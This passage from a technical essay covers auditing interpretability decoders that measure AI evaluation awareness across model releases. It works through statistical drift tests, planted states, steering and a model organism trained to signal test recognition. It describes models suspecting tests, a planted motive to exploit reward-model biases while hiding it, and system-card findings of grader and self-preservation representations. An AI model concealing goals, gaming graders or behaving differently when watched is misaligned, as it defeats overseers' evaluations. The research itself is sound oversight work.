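8. Calculate the uncertainty in a way that allows for related answers.
9. For the questions that pass, test whether the two releases are equivalent within a margin set in advance.

Step 1 deals with a decoder that has simply started to answer "yes" more often. If "yes" indicates suspicion on every question, this habit looks like a rise in suspicion. With mixed wording, it raises scores on half of the questions and lowers them on the other half, so the total stays about the same and the individual questions show DIF in opposite directions. The total therefore remains a good basis for matching, but the auditor has to look at the questions separately. Sühr and colleagues warn that a model which gives the same answer to everything, as some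 language models do, can look balanced on a personality test with mixed wording because its scores average near the middle of the scale.

Mixed wording doesn't help against every kind of drift. If a new decoder is more likely to interpret an activation as a sign of a test, it will answer "yes" more often when asked about a test and "no" more often when asked whether the situation is real. Both changes increase the measured suspicion.

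Step 7 matters because false alarms accumulate across questions. If none of 40 questions has real DIF and the tests are independent, testing each at the 5% level gives an 87% chance that at least one will fail. Dhar and colleagues use the Benjamini-Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the failed questions. The auditor sorts the 40 p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one that is no greater than 0.05 × its rank/40, and fails every question up to and including that one.

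Related answers (step 8) are easy to overlook. Twenty samples from one activation give a more precise reading of that activation, but they aren't 20 separate cases. Different questions about the same run also overlap. If $m$ answers per run have an average correlation of $\rho$, then $n$ answers carry about as much information about an average as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. For ten questions on 200 runs with a correlation of 0.6, the 2,000 answers are worth only about 310.

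Torrielli and colleagues provide a good example for this step. They repeated their comparisons on 1,000 random resamples, keeping all 300 answers for each secret word together, and then did the same while resampling words, prompts and oracle questions at once. An auditor can do this with scenarios and questions, or add a separate random term for each to the logistic model. Neither approach accounts for random variation in training a single decoder, which affects every answer it gives.

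### Showing that a question stayed the same

A question that has changed can still pass a DIF test if the test has too little data. To show that a question has stayed the same, the auditor has to choose the largest acceptable difference, called the margin, and then show that the real difference is smaller. The simplest way is to calculate a 90% confidence interval for the difference and check that all of it lies within the margin. This is equivalent to two one-sided tests at the 5% level, one against each end of the margin.

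Suppose the margin is 0.43 logits, about where ETS starts to consider DIF more than negligible, and a question differs by 0.10 logits between releases. With the 400 answers of the first example, the interval runs from about −0.32 to 0.52. The question passes the DIF test because the interval includes zero, but it fails the equivalence test because 0.52 is outside the margin, so the auditor can't conclude either that the question differs between releases or that it is equivalent. With 1,600 answers and the same difference, the interval would shrink to between −0.11 and 0.31, and the auditor could call the question equivalent.

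A margin that is acceptable for one question may be too wide for all of them together. If every question drifted upwards by 0.43 logits, a suspicion rate of 10% would become almost 15%, nearly a third of the rise from 10% to 25% in the running example. The auditor should therefore run a second equivalence test on the average of the anchors, with a tighter margin. That margin should depend on the decision the audit informs. An auditor who would delay a release over a 5-point rise can't tolerate a drift that produces 5 points by itself.

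### What to do with questions that fail

If only a few questions fail, the auditor can drop them, provided that the others still cover the construct. For instance, dropping every question about who will read the answer would leave a measure of something narrower than suspicion of being tested. The auditor can instead keep the failed questions and let each have its own difficulty in each release. They then still help to distinguish suspicious from unsuspicious runs within a release, but do not contribute to the comparison of averages between releases. Questions with non-uniform DIF also need a separate slope in each release. In either case, publishing the result with and without the failed questions would be sensible.

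If the anchors can't support a common scale, an auditor may still be able to ask the same question about all 200 scenarios and compare how they rank by suspicion within each release, since a constant shift in scores doesn't change the ranking. This would show whether different scenarios raise suspicion in the new release, though not whether suspicion has increased overall. The comparison wouldn't work if the shift varied between scenarios, as it might if some of them had leaked into the training data.

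An auditor should withdraw the comparison and report each release's readings separately if most of the anchors fail, or if two equally defensible sets of anchors lead to opposite conclusions. The comparison of Qwen3.6-27B and Gemma-2-9B is one such case, because nobody has evidence for preferring "jump" and "smile" as anchors over "salt" and "gold".

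## Testing with planted and manipulated states

Tests for differential item functioning can miss a shift that moves all of a decoder's readings together. To rule out such a shift, an auditor needs evidence from outside the decoder. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues give the example of two iron filings that look alike and weigh the same. Only one is magnetised, and nobody can tell which without a magnet. Auditors can similarly intervene on a language model by retraining it, rewriting its input or changing its activations partway through a computation.

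### The same fact in every version

The most direct check is to plant a known state in both releases. The auditor fine-tunes a copy of each release on the same documents, questions both copies to confirm that they learned the content, and then runs the decoder on them and on untouched copies. In an invented example, the planted fact appears in 5% of the decoder's readings on the untouched old release and 65% on its planted copy. For the new release, the figures are 20% and 80%. Planting adds 60 points in both releases, so the loading seems unchanged, while the intercept rose by 15 points.

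The motive planted in Claude Haiku 3.5 was elaborate. The model's training documents described an invented Oxford paper on 52 biases of reward models, and further training taught it to act on 47 of them and conceal that it was doing so. Anthropic reports in a post about the work that an AI auditor with an NLA, but without access to the training data, uncovered the motive in 12% to 15% of attempts, compared with less than 3% for auditors without an NLA. A developer could plant the same motive in the next Haiku and repeat the test. The NLA's descriptions would be a better basis for comparing the two versions than the success rate, which also depends on the auditor's skill.

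Training two releases on the same documents may not produce the same state in both. A more capable release may learn the fact from fewer examples or draw further conclusions from it, and Nutter and colleagues found that the side effects of training changed even with how it was applied. The auditor can reduce this problem by saving checkpoints during fine-tuning and comparing those at which both releases give the planted answer equally often. Repeating the comparison at several frequencies of the planted answer also shows whether the readings rise at the same rate in both releases. The matching is imperfect, because two models can give the same answer equally often while representing it differently.

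### Paired prompts and placebo edits

An auditor can also change only the prompt, not the model. Each scenario then has one version that should make the model suspect a test and a placebo version with an edit of similar size that should not make it suspicious. Here is an invented example for releases A and B, whose readings differed by 0.15.

| Line added to the scenario | Reading on A | Reading on B |
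|---|---|---|
| None | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| "This conversation is an evaluation." | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| "The user just asked for an evaluation of a used car." | 0.35 | 0.60 |

Announcing a test raises both readings by 0.16, but the loadings are probably unequal. The line about the car, which contains the word but doesn't announce a test, raises A's reading by 0.01 and B's by 0.11. The announcement therefore adds 0.15 beyond the placebo on A and only 0.05 on B, so most of B's response is probably to the word. Klein's edits to reviews and biographies served a similar purpose for probes.

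Real benchmarks contain nuisance variables that are just as easy to miss. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) uses a model that signals when it recognises an evaluation. In the paper's prompts from BBH, a capability benchmark, the first word was either "Answer" or "Make", and that word alone predicted the signal with an AUROC of 0.973. A decoder that recovered only the first word would therefore have appeared highly accurate.

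### Steering at graded strengths

In steering, researchers add a direction associated with the construct to the target model's activations and see how the reading changes. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that, on all six evaluations, the NLA's measure rose when they steered towards evaluation awareness and fell when they steered away from it. They added the direction at every layer, at a strength of 0.1 (a tenth of the average activation length at the middle layer). They also re-analysed transcripts from nine alignment evaluations with steering from 0 to −0.1. Six showed almost no awareness even without steering. On the other three, the NLA's measure and the model's own mentions of testing both fell steadily as the steering became stronger.

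To compare two releases, the auditor plots the reading against the steering strength $a$ for each. In the linear model, the average reading on release $g$ is

$$R_g(a) = \tau_g + \lambda_g(\eta_g + k_g a)$$

where $k_g$ is how much one unit of steering changes the state. The slope of this line is $\lambda_g k_g$, so two equal slopes show equal loadings only if steering affects both releases equally. That isn't guaranteed. The auditor normally has to build a new direction for each release, and a tenth of the usual activation length may be a stronger push in one than in the other.

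Steering suspicion downwards may be more informative, because a model's suspicion of a test can't fall below zero. Once it reaches zero, the reading should level off at the intercept $\tau_g$, which in the running example would be 0.10 on A and 0.25 on B. The unsteered readings of 0.34 and 0.49 are both 0.24 above these intercepts, so if the slopes are equal, the auditor would conclude that suspicion had not changed from A to B.

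Fraser-Taliente and colleagues added the direction at every layer, including the one the NLA reads, so the NLA received the added vector directly. It could have responded to that vector even if the target model had made no use of it, and its reading could have kept falling after the model's suspicion had reached zero. Steering the early tokens and reading later ones would reduce this problem, though attention could still carry some of the vector forward.

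Steering with a direction can also change a state that the same direction does not detect. Donnelly and colleagues steered their model with a direction computed by contrasting evaluation and deployment prompts. On WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, steering towards evaluation raised the share of responses in which the model signalled that it was being tested from 15% to 38%, and steering towards deployment lowered the share to 1%. When they used the same direction as a probe on WildChat, it predicted these signals no better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.48. A decoder that responds correctly to steering may therefore miss suspicion that arises naturally.

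### Steering by editing a description

With an NLA, researchers can produce the steering vector by editing the decoder's own text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, ending in "grab it", and the NLA's description at the line break mentioned a rabbit. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in the description, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two reconstructions to the model's activation at the line break. About half the attempts succeeded, and some completions were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

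This is causal evidence that the description captured something the model was using, but steering might simply have made the word "mouse" more likely. A second experiment makes that explanation less plausible. The researchers asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number while the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones, and the model almost always gave an even number. They then replaced "reward" with "penalty" in the NLA's descriptions and steered the model with the difference between the original and edited versions. The model gave odd numbers more often than it did with a random vector, even though the edit didn't mention odd numbers. But the setting is fragile, and the original behaviour appears not to replicate on Anthropic's public interface.

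Editing a description can reveal a mistake that reconstruction scores miss. In Denamganaï's thought experiment, the verbalizer swaps "test" and "deployment", and the reconstructor swaps them back. If an auditor changed "deployment" to "test" in the description, the reconstructor would produce the activation for deployment, and steering with it would push the model's behaviour the wrong way.

An auditor could make the same edit on two releases to check whether a word plays the same causal role in both, but an edit could fail on one release for other reasons. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also replaced the whole activation at the line break with the edited reconstruction. This consistently produced "mouse" on Haiku 3.5 but did not change the rhyme on Opus 4.6. The Haiku NLA read a layer where earlier work had located the planning, and the Opus NLA may have read a less suitable one. The different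 results therefore don't show that "mouse" meant something different in the two NLAs.

### Agreement between methods

In 1959 the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed measuring several traits with each of several methods and putting all the correlations in one table, the multitrait-multimethod matrix. Scores for the same trait from two methods should correlate, and more strongly than scores for different traits from one method. If the correlation isn't stronger, the scores may mostly reflect the method.

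For a decoder, the traits could be suspicion of a test and recognition of an exam layout, and the second method could be asking the target model a follow-up question. Part of the matrix might look like this, with invented values.

| Correlation of the decoder's suspicion reading with | Old release | New release |
|---|---|---|
| Suspicion, by follow-up question | 0.60 | 0.35 |
| Exam layout, by the decoder | 0.30 | 0.70 |
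| Exam layout, by follow-up question | 0.20 | 0.45 |

On the new release, the decoder's suspicion reading agrees more with its own layout reading than with the other measure of suspicion. That reading may have drifted towards measuring layout, or the new release may really have become more suspicious of prompts that look like exams. The auditor can check this by looking at the follow-up answers alone, since a real change in the model should make suspicion and layout more closely related there too.

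Methods for measuring evaluation awareness can disagree sharply. Donnelly and colleagues cite tests in which the UK AI Security Institute asked Claude models after an interaction whether it had been an evaluation. Claude Opus 4.6 identified 45.5% of evaluations, up from 12.5% for Opus 4.5, but it spontaneously mentioned being evaluated in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11.0%. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Claude Opus 4.8* that Anthropic measured more verbalized awareness in Opus 4.8 than in recent models, while data from the auditing tool Petri suggested the opposite. An auditor who validated a decoder against only one such measure could therefore reach opposite conclusions depending on which measure they chose.

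Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn that a follow-up question lets the model combine clues it had not combined earlier, and that the model may not answer honestly. Methods can also agree because they share a bias. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a forum post, raises this concern about evaluators that come largely from one model family. An NLA, its grader and the target model often come from one family too. Even perfect correlations would not reveal a constant shift between releases.

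### Evaluation awareness without ground truth

A model's belief that it is being tested can't be checked directly, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked whether their readings changed when that belief should change. Besides steering the model, they compared readings from 16 evaluations with readings from real use of Claude. As a harder control, they included real traffic that Anthropic had flagged for harmful content or attempts to bypass the model's safeguards, because such traffic can resemble a safety test.

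The two false alarms among 50 coding transcripts served as a rough noise floor of 4%. Measured awareness exceeded 5% on 10 of the 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten the model never mentioned a test. Verbalized awareness exceeded 5% on only one evaluation. The individual rates in Anthropic's post include 16% on a test of destructive actions while coding, 26% on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, and less than 1% on ordinary claude.ai conversations.

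The contrast is in the expected direction, but two cases out of 50 are compatible with a true false-alarm rate of about 0.5% to 14%. A rate just above 5% is therefore weak evidence of awareness, while 26% is much harder to dismiss as noise.

The grader's rule is a more serious problem for comparisons between releases. It counted both "this is a safety evaluation context" and "Consistent with swebench task format" as signs of awareness. The first phrase describes a belief about the situation, but the second could come from a model that recognises a familiar kind of problem without concluding that anyone is testing it. Phrases like the second could become more common in a new release even if the model's beliefs about being tested have not changed.

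For the realism check, Claude rewrote the prompts of eleven evaluations. One chemistry question with four answer choices became a message from someone who had just synthesised a compound and wanted help identifying it. Measured awareness never rose, although several differences were within noise. Claude changed only the user prompts, so any clues in the system prompts remained. A placebo would rewrite each question just as heavily but leave it looking like an exam. If measured awareness then fell by as much as in the realism check, the NLA would probably be responding to familiar wording.

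All of these checks used Opus 4.6. Joshi and colleagues warn that an intervention supports a claim only under the conditions tested, so the next release would need its own checks.

### A model organism with a visible marker

Donnelly and colleagues tried to create the missing ground truth by training Qwen3.5-27B to put a section sign (§) in its answer whenever it recognises an evaluation, without discussing the subject in its written reasoning. They first trained it on 164,470 synthetic documents about the X100, an invented series of models that behave this way. They then trained it on responses from which another model had removed any discussion of evaluations or the sign. Researchers can use the sign as a label for each response and compare it with a decoder's reading.

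The sign does respond to the idea of evaluation. With a system prompt that identified the model as an X100, it appeared in 99.7% of responses on MMLU and 15% on WildChat. When the researchers added a statement that the interaction was not an evaluation, the rate fell below 1% on all 14 datasets they tested, which would not have happened if the model reacted only to a mention of evaluation.

But the sign seems to measure one kind of awareness much better than another. Across 3,176 prompts, it tended to appear where the original Qwen model had remarked that the prompt looked like a test question (a rank correlation of 0.42). Its correlation with remarks about someone's intention to evaluate the model was slightly negative (−0.09). This difference may be partly due to how the researchers selected training examples. They kept benchmark responses only if they had the sign and WildChat responses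 only if they didn't, which could have taught the model to associate the sign with the benchmark format.

The researchers then tested three kinds of tool, all built on the original Qwen model and applied unchanged to the fine-tuned one. The first was an activation oracle, which they asked, "Does the model believe it is in evaluation or in deployment?" The second was linear probes, and the third was the Jacobian Lens, which converts an activation into scores for words, here words about evaluation and deployment. Each tool had to predict the sign from activations recorded before the sign appeared. The table gives the AUROC of the best version of each tool at the position just before the model starts reasoning.

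| Dataset | Linear probe | Jacobian Lens | Activation oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.56 |
| BBH | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| EvalAwareBench | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.70 |
| Triggers | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Median | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.63 |

These results are probably optimistic, because the researchers picked the best of ten probes, 22 lens readouts and 18 oracle readouts by their scores on these same datasets. BBH also has the problem with its opening words. The oracle's model still reached a median of 0.58 with its special training switched off, using its own best readout, so the training added little. Donnelly and colleagues conclude that none of the tools is reliable yet, even though they consider this an easy setting.

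This result is compatible with the more encouraging NLA results, because the tasks were different. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues compared groups of transcripts, whereas Donnelly and colleagues predicted individual responses and did not test NLAs. If scores are normally distributed, an AUROC of 0.63 corresponds to a gap of about half a standard deviation between two groups. That is too small to classify one transcript with any confidence, but with 200 transcripts in each group the gap would be almost five standard errors. An auditor might therefore trust a decoder to detect a change in the average but not to pick out the suspicious transcripts.

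The oracle may have performed poorly because it cannot read suspicion, or because fine-tuning changed how the model represents suspicion. The sign may also reflect exam format while the question asks about a belief, or the model may not yet have recognised the evaluation when the researchers recorded its activations. Training a second oracle on the fine-tuned model would help test whether fine-tuning changed the representation.

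The sign also depends on whether the model applies the rule it learned. On one multiple-choice safety benchmark, adding the X100 system prompt raised the sign's rate from 0.5% to 19%, probably more by reminding the model of the rule than by making it suspicious. If an auditor trained two releases to use the sign, one might use it more often simply because it follows the rule more consistently.

### Comparisons in system cards

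*Anthropic's System Card (2026)* for Claude Opus 5, a report on safety and capability tests, describes an AI investigator that used an NLA on transcripts flagged as concerning, mostly from an early snapshot of the model. Claude grouped the findings into themes, and people reviewed them. One theme was that the model represented its task as having a grader, and another was that it represented notes to its future sessions as self-preservation. The NLA section gives no rates.

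Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 uses a similar procedure, also reports no rates, and describes the findings as consistent with those for earlier models. It lists the grader theme again but not self-preservation. Because the investigator saw only flagged transcripts and the list is a selection of interesting behaviours, this omission doesn't show that the new model represents self-preservation less often.

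Each release has probably had its own decoder. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that Anthropic's NLAs for frontier models typically start from early snapshots of Claude models. According to *White-Box Interpretability*, an online summary of the Claude Mythos Preview system card, that model's verbalizer was an earlier version of Mythos Preview. The NLA sections of the two later cards don't identify which model Anthropic built the decoder from. If Anthropic kept to its usual practice, a comparison between these releases would change both the target model and the decoder.

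*Evaluation Awareness*, another summary of the Mythos Preview card, reports that an analysis of the model's internals found signs in about 29% of transcripts that the model was considering whether it was in a test. That is close to the 26% for Opus 4.6 on SWE-bench Verified, but the scenarios differ and the counting rules may too. The rate also depends heavily on the unit of counting, since the same analysis found clear internal signs of awareness in only 6.8% of individual turns.

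Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 describes evaluation awareness as significant and not always verbalized, as with Opus 4.8, and introduces more detailed ways to measure it. A developer who introduces a new measure has to run it on the older model too before comparing the two models.

The UK AI Security Institute tested whether models could distinguish real deployment data from synthetic copies, and the Opus 5 card reproduces the results. The institute used new prompts that made every model more accurate, so it reran the older models with the same prompts. Opus 5 was right 95% of the time, while four earlier models ranged from 72% (Opus 4.7) to 88% (Mythos 5). If the institute had reused the older models' earlier scores, part of the apparent improvement would have come from the prompts. These tests questioned the models directly instead of using a decoder, but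 the same approach would work for a decoder.

### Separating a real rise from drift

In the running example, the share of suspicious transcripts rose from 10% to 25%. To find out why, the auditor could run each scenario three times: unchanged, with a statement that it is not a test, and with a statement that it is. The two statements give each release a low and a high reference point. If $r$ is the unchanged rate and $r_{\text{no}}$ and $r_{\text{yes}}$ are the rates with the statements, the calibrated rate is

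$$p = \frac{r - r_{\text{no}}}{r_{\text{yes}} - r_{\text{no}}}$$

The table shows two invented outcomes for the new release.

| | "Not a test" | Unchanged | "A test" | Calibrated rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old release | 2% | 10% | 82% | 10% |
| New release, if suspicion rose | 3% | 25% | 83% | 28% |
| New release, if the mapping drifted | 17% | 25% | 97% | 10% |

In the last row, the decoder reports suspicion 15 points more often whatever the model believes, and calibration removes the whole rise.

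This works only if the statements produce the same beliefs in both releases. In Donnelly and colleagues' experiments, the statement that there was no evaluation worked almost everywhere. The statement that there was an evaluation was much less dependable. The sign appeared in 99.9% of answers on MMLU but in 0.4% on a test of misaligned behaviour by agents. The low reference point is therefore probably more reliable than the high one, at least for models like theirs.

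A very suspicious release might not believe the statement that there is no test. Its low reference point would be too high, and the auditor would mistake a real rise in suspicion for drift. The auditor can get two more estimates of the low point by steering the model away from suspicion and by measuring the rate on ordinary traffic. Neither depends on the model believing a statement. If all three estimates rose by about 15 points, drift would be the best explanation. If only the estimate based on the statement rose, the auditor should suspect that the model had stopped believing it.

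Behaviour can provide further evidence. If steering against suspicion makes the new release behave worse in the flagged scenarios but hardly affects the others, that would suggest the model suspected a test in the flagged scenarios and that this suspicion influenced its behaviour. Finding no change in the flagged scenarios would be less informative, because a model can suspect a test and behave the same way regardless.

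### From planted states to natural ones

Researchers usually plant a fact by repeating it in thousands of documents. This may make the fact easier to read than a belief the model formed on its own, so success on planted facts is limited evidence that a decoder can read a suspicion that arose naturally. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also raise the possibility that some information in activations can't be put into words. A model with a hidden trigger for bad behaviour, for example, may be unable to describe the trigger even though other tools can detect it. A decoder that reads planted facts equally well on two releases could miss such information on both.

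However, planted states aren't always easy to read. Karvonen and colleagues' oracles recovered only about 14% of the invented biographical facts on open models, and none of Donnelly and colleagues' tools reliably predicted the section sign. An auditor can make the test more realistic by planting a belief indirectly. For example, the auditor could train a model on several clues that a company's requests are tests, without stating this directly, and then confirm from the model's behaviour that it has inferred it.

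A decoder can also keep measuring one construct after a model changes but stop measuring another. After fine-tuning, Nutter and colleagues' frozen probes still separated true statements from false ones, but their readings on real and fictional entities changed considerably. Reading secret words equally well on two releases is therefore only weak evidence that a decoder's readings of suspicion are comparable between them. The auditor should plant a state as close as possible to the one being audited, along with a similar but distinct state, such as the belief that the prompt came from an old exam but that a real student needs the answer. If the decoder reads this second state as suspicion of a test on the new release but not on the old one, the auditor has found construct drift, even if the planted beliefs about testing produce identical readings on both releases.
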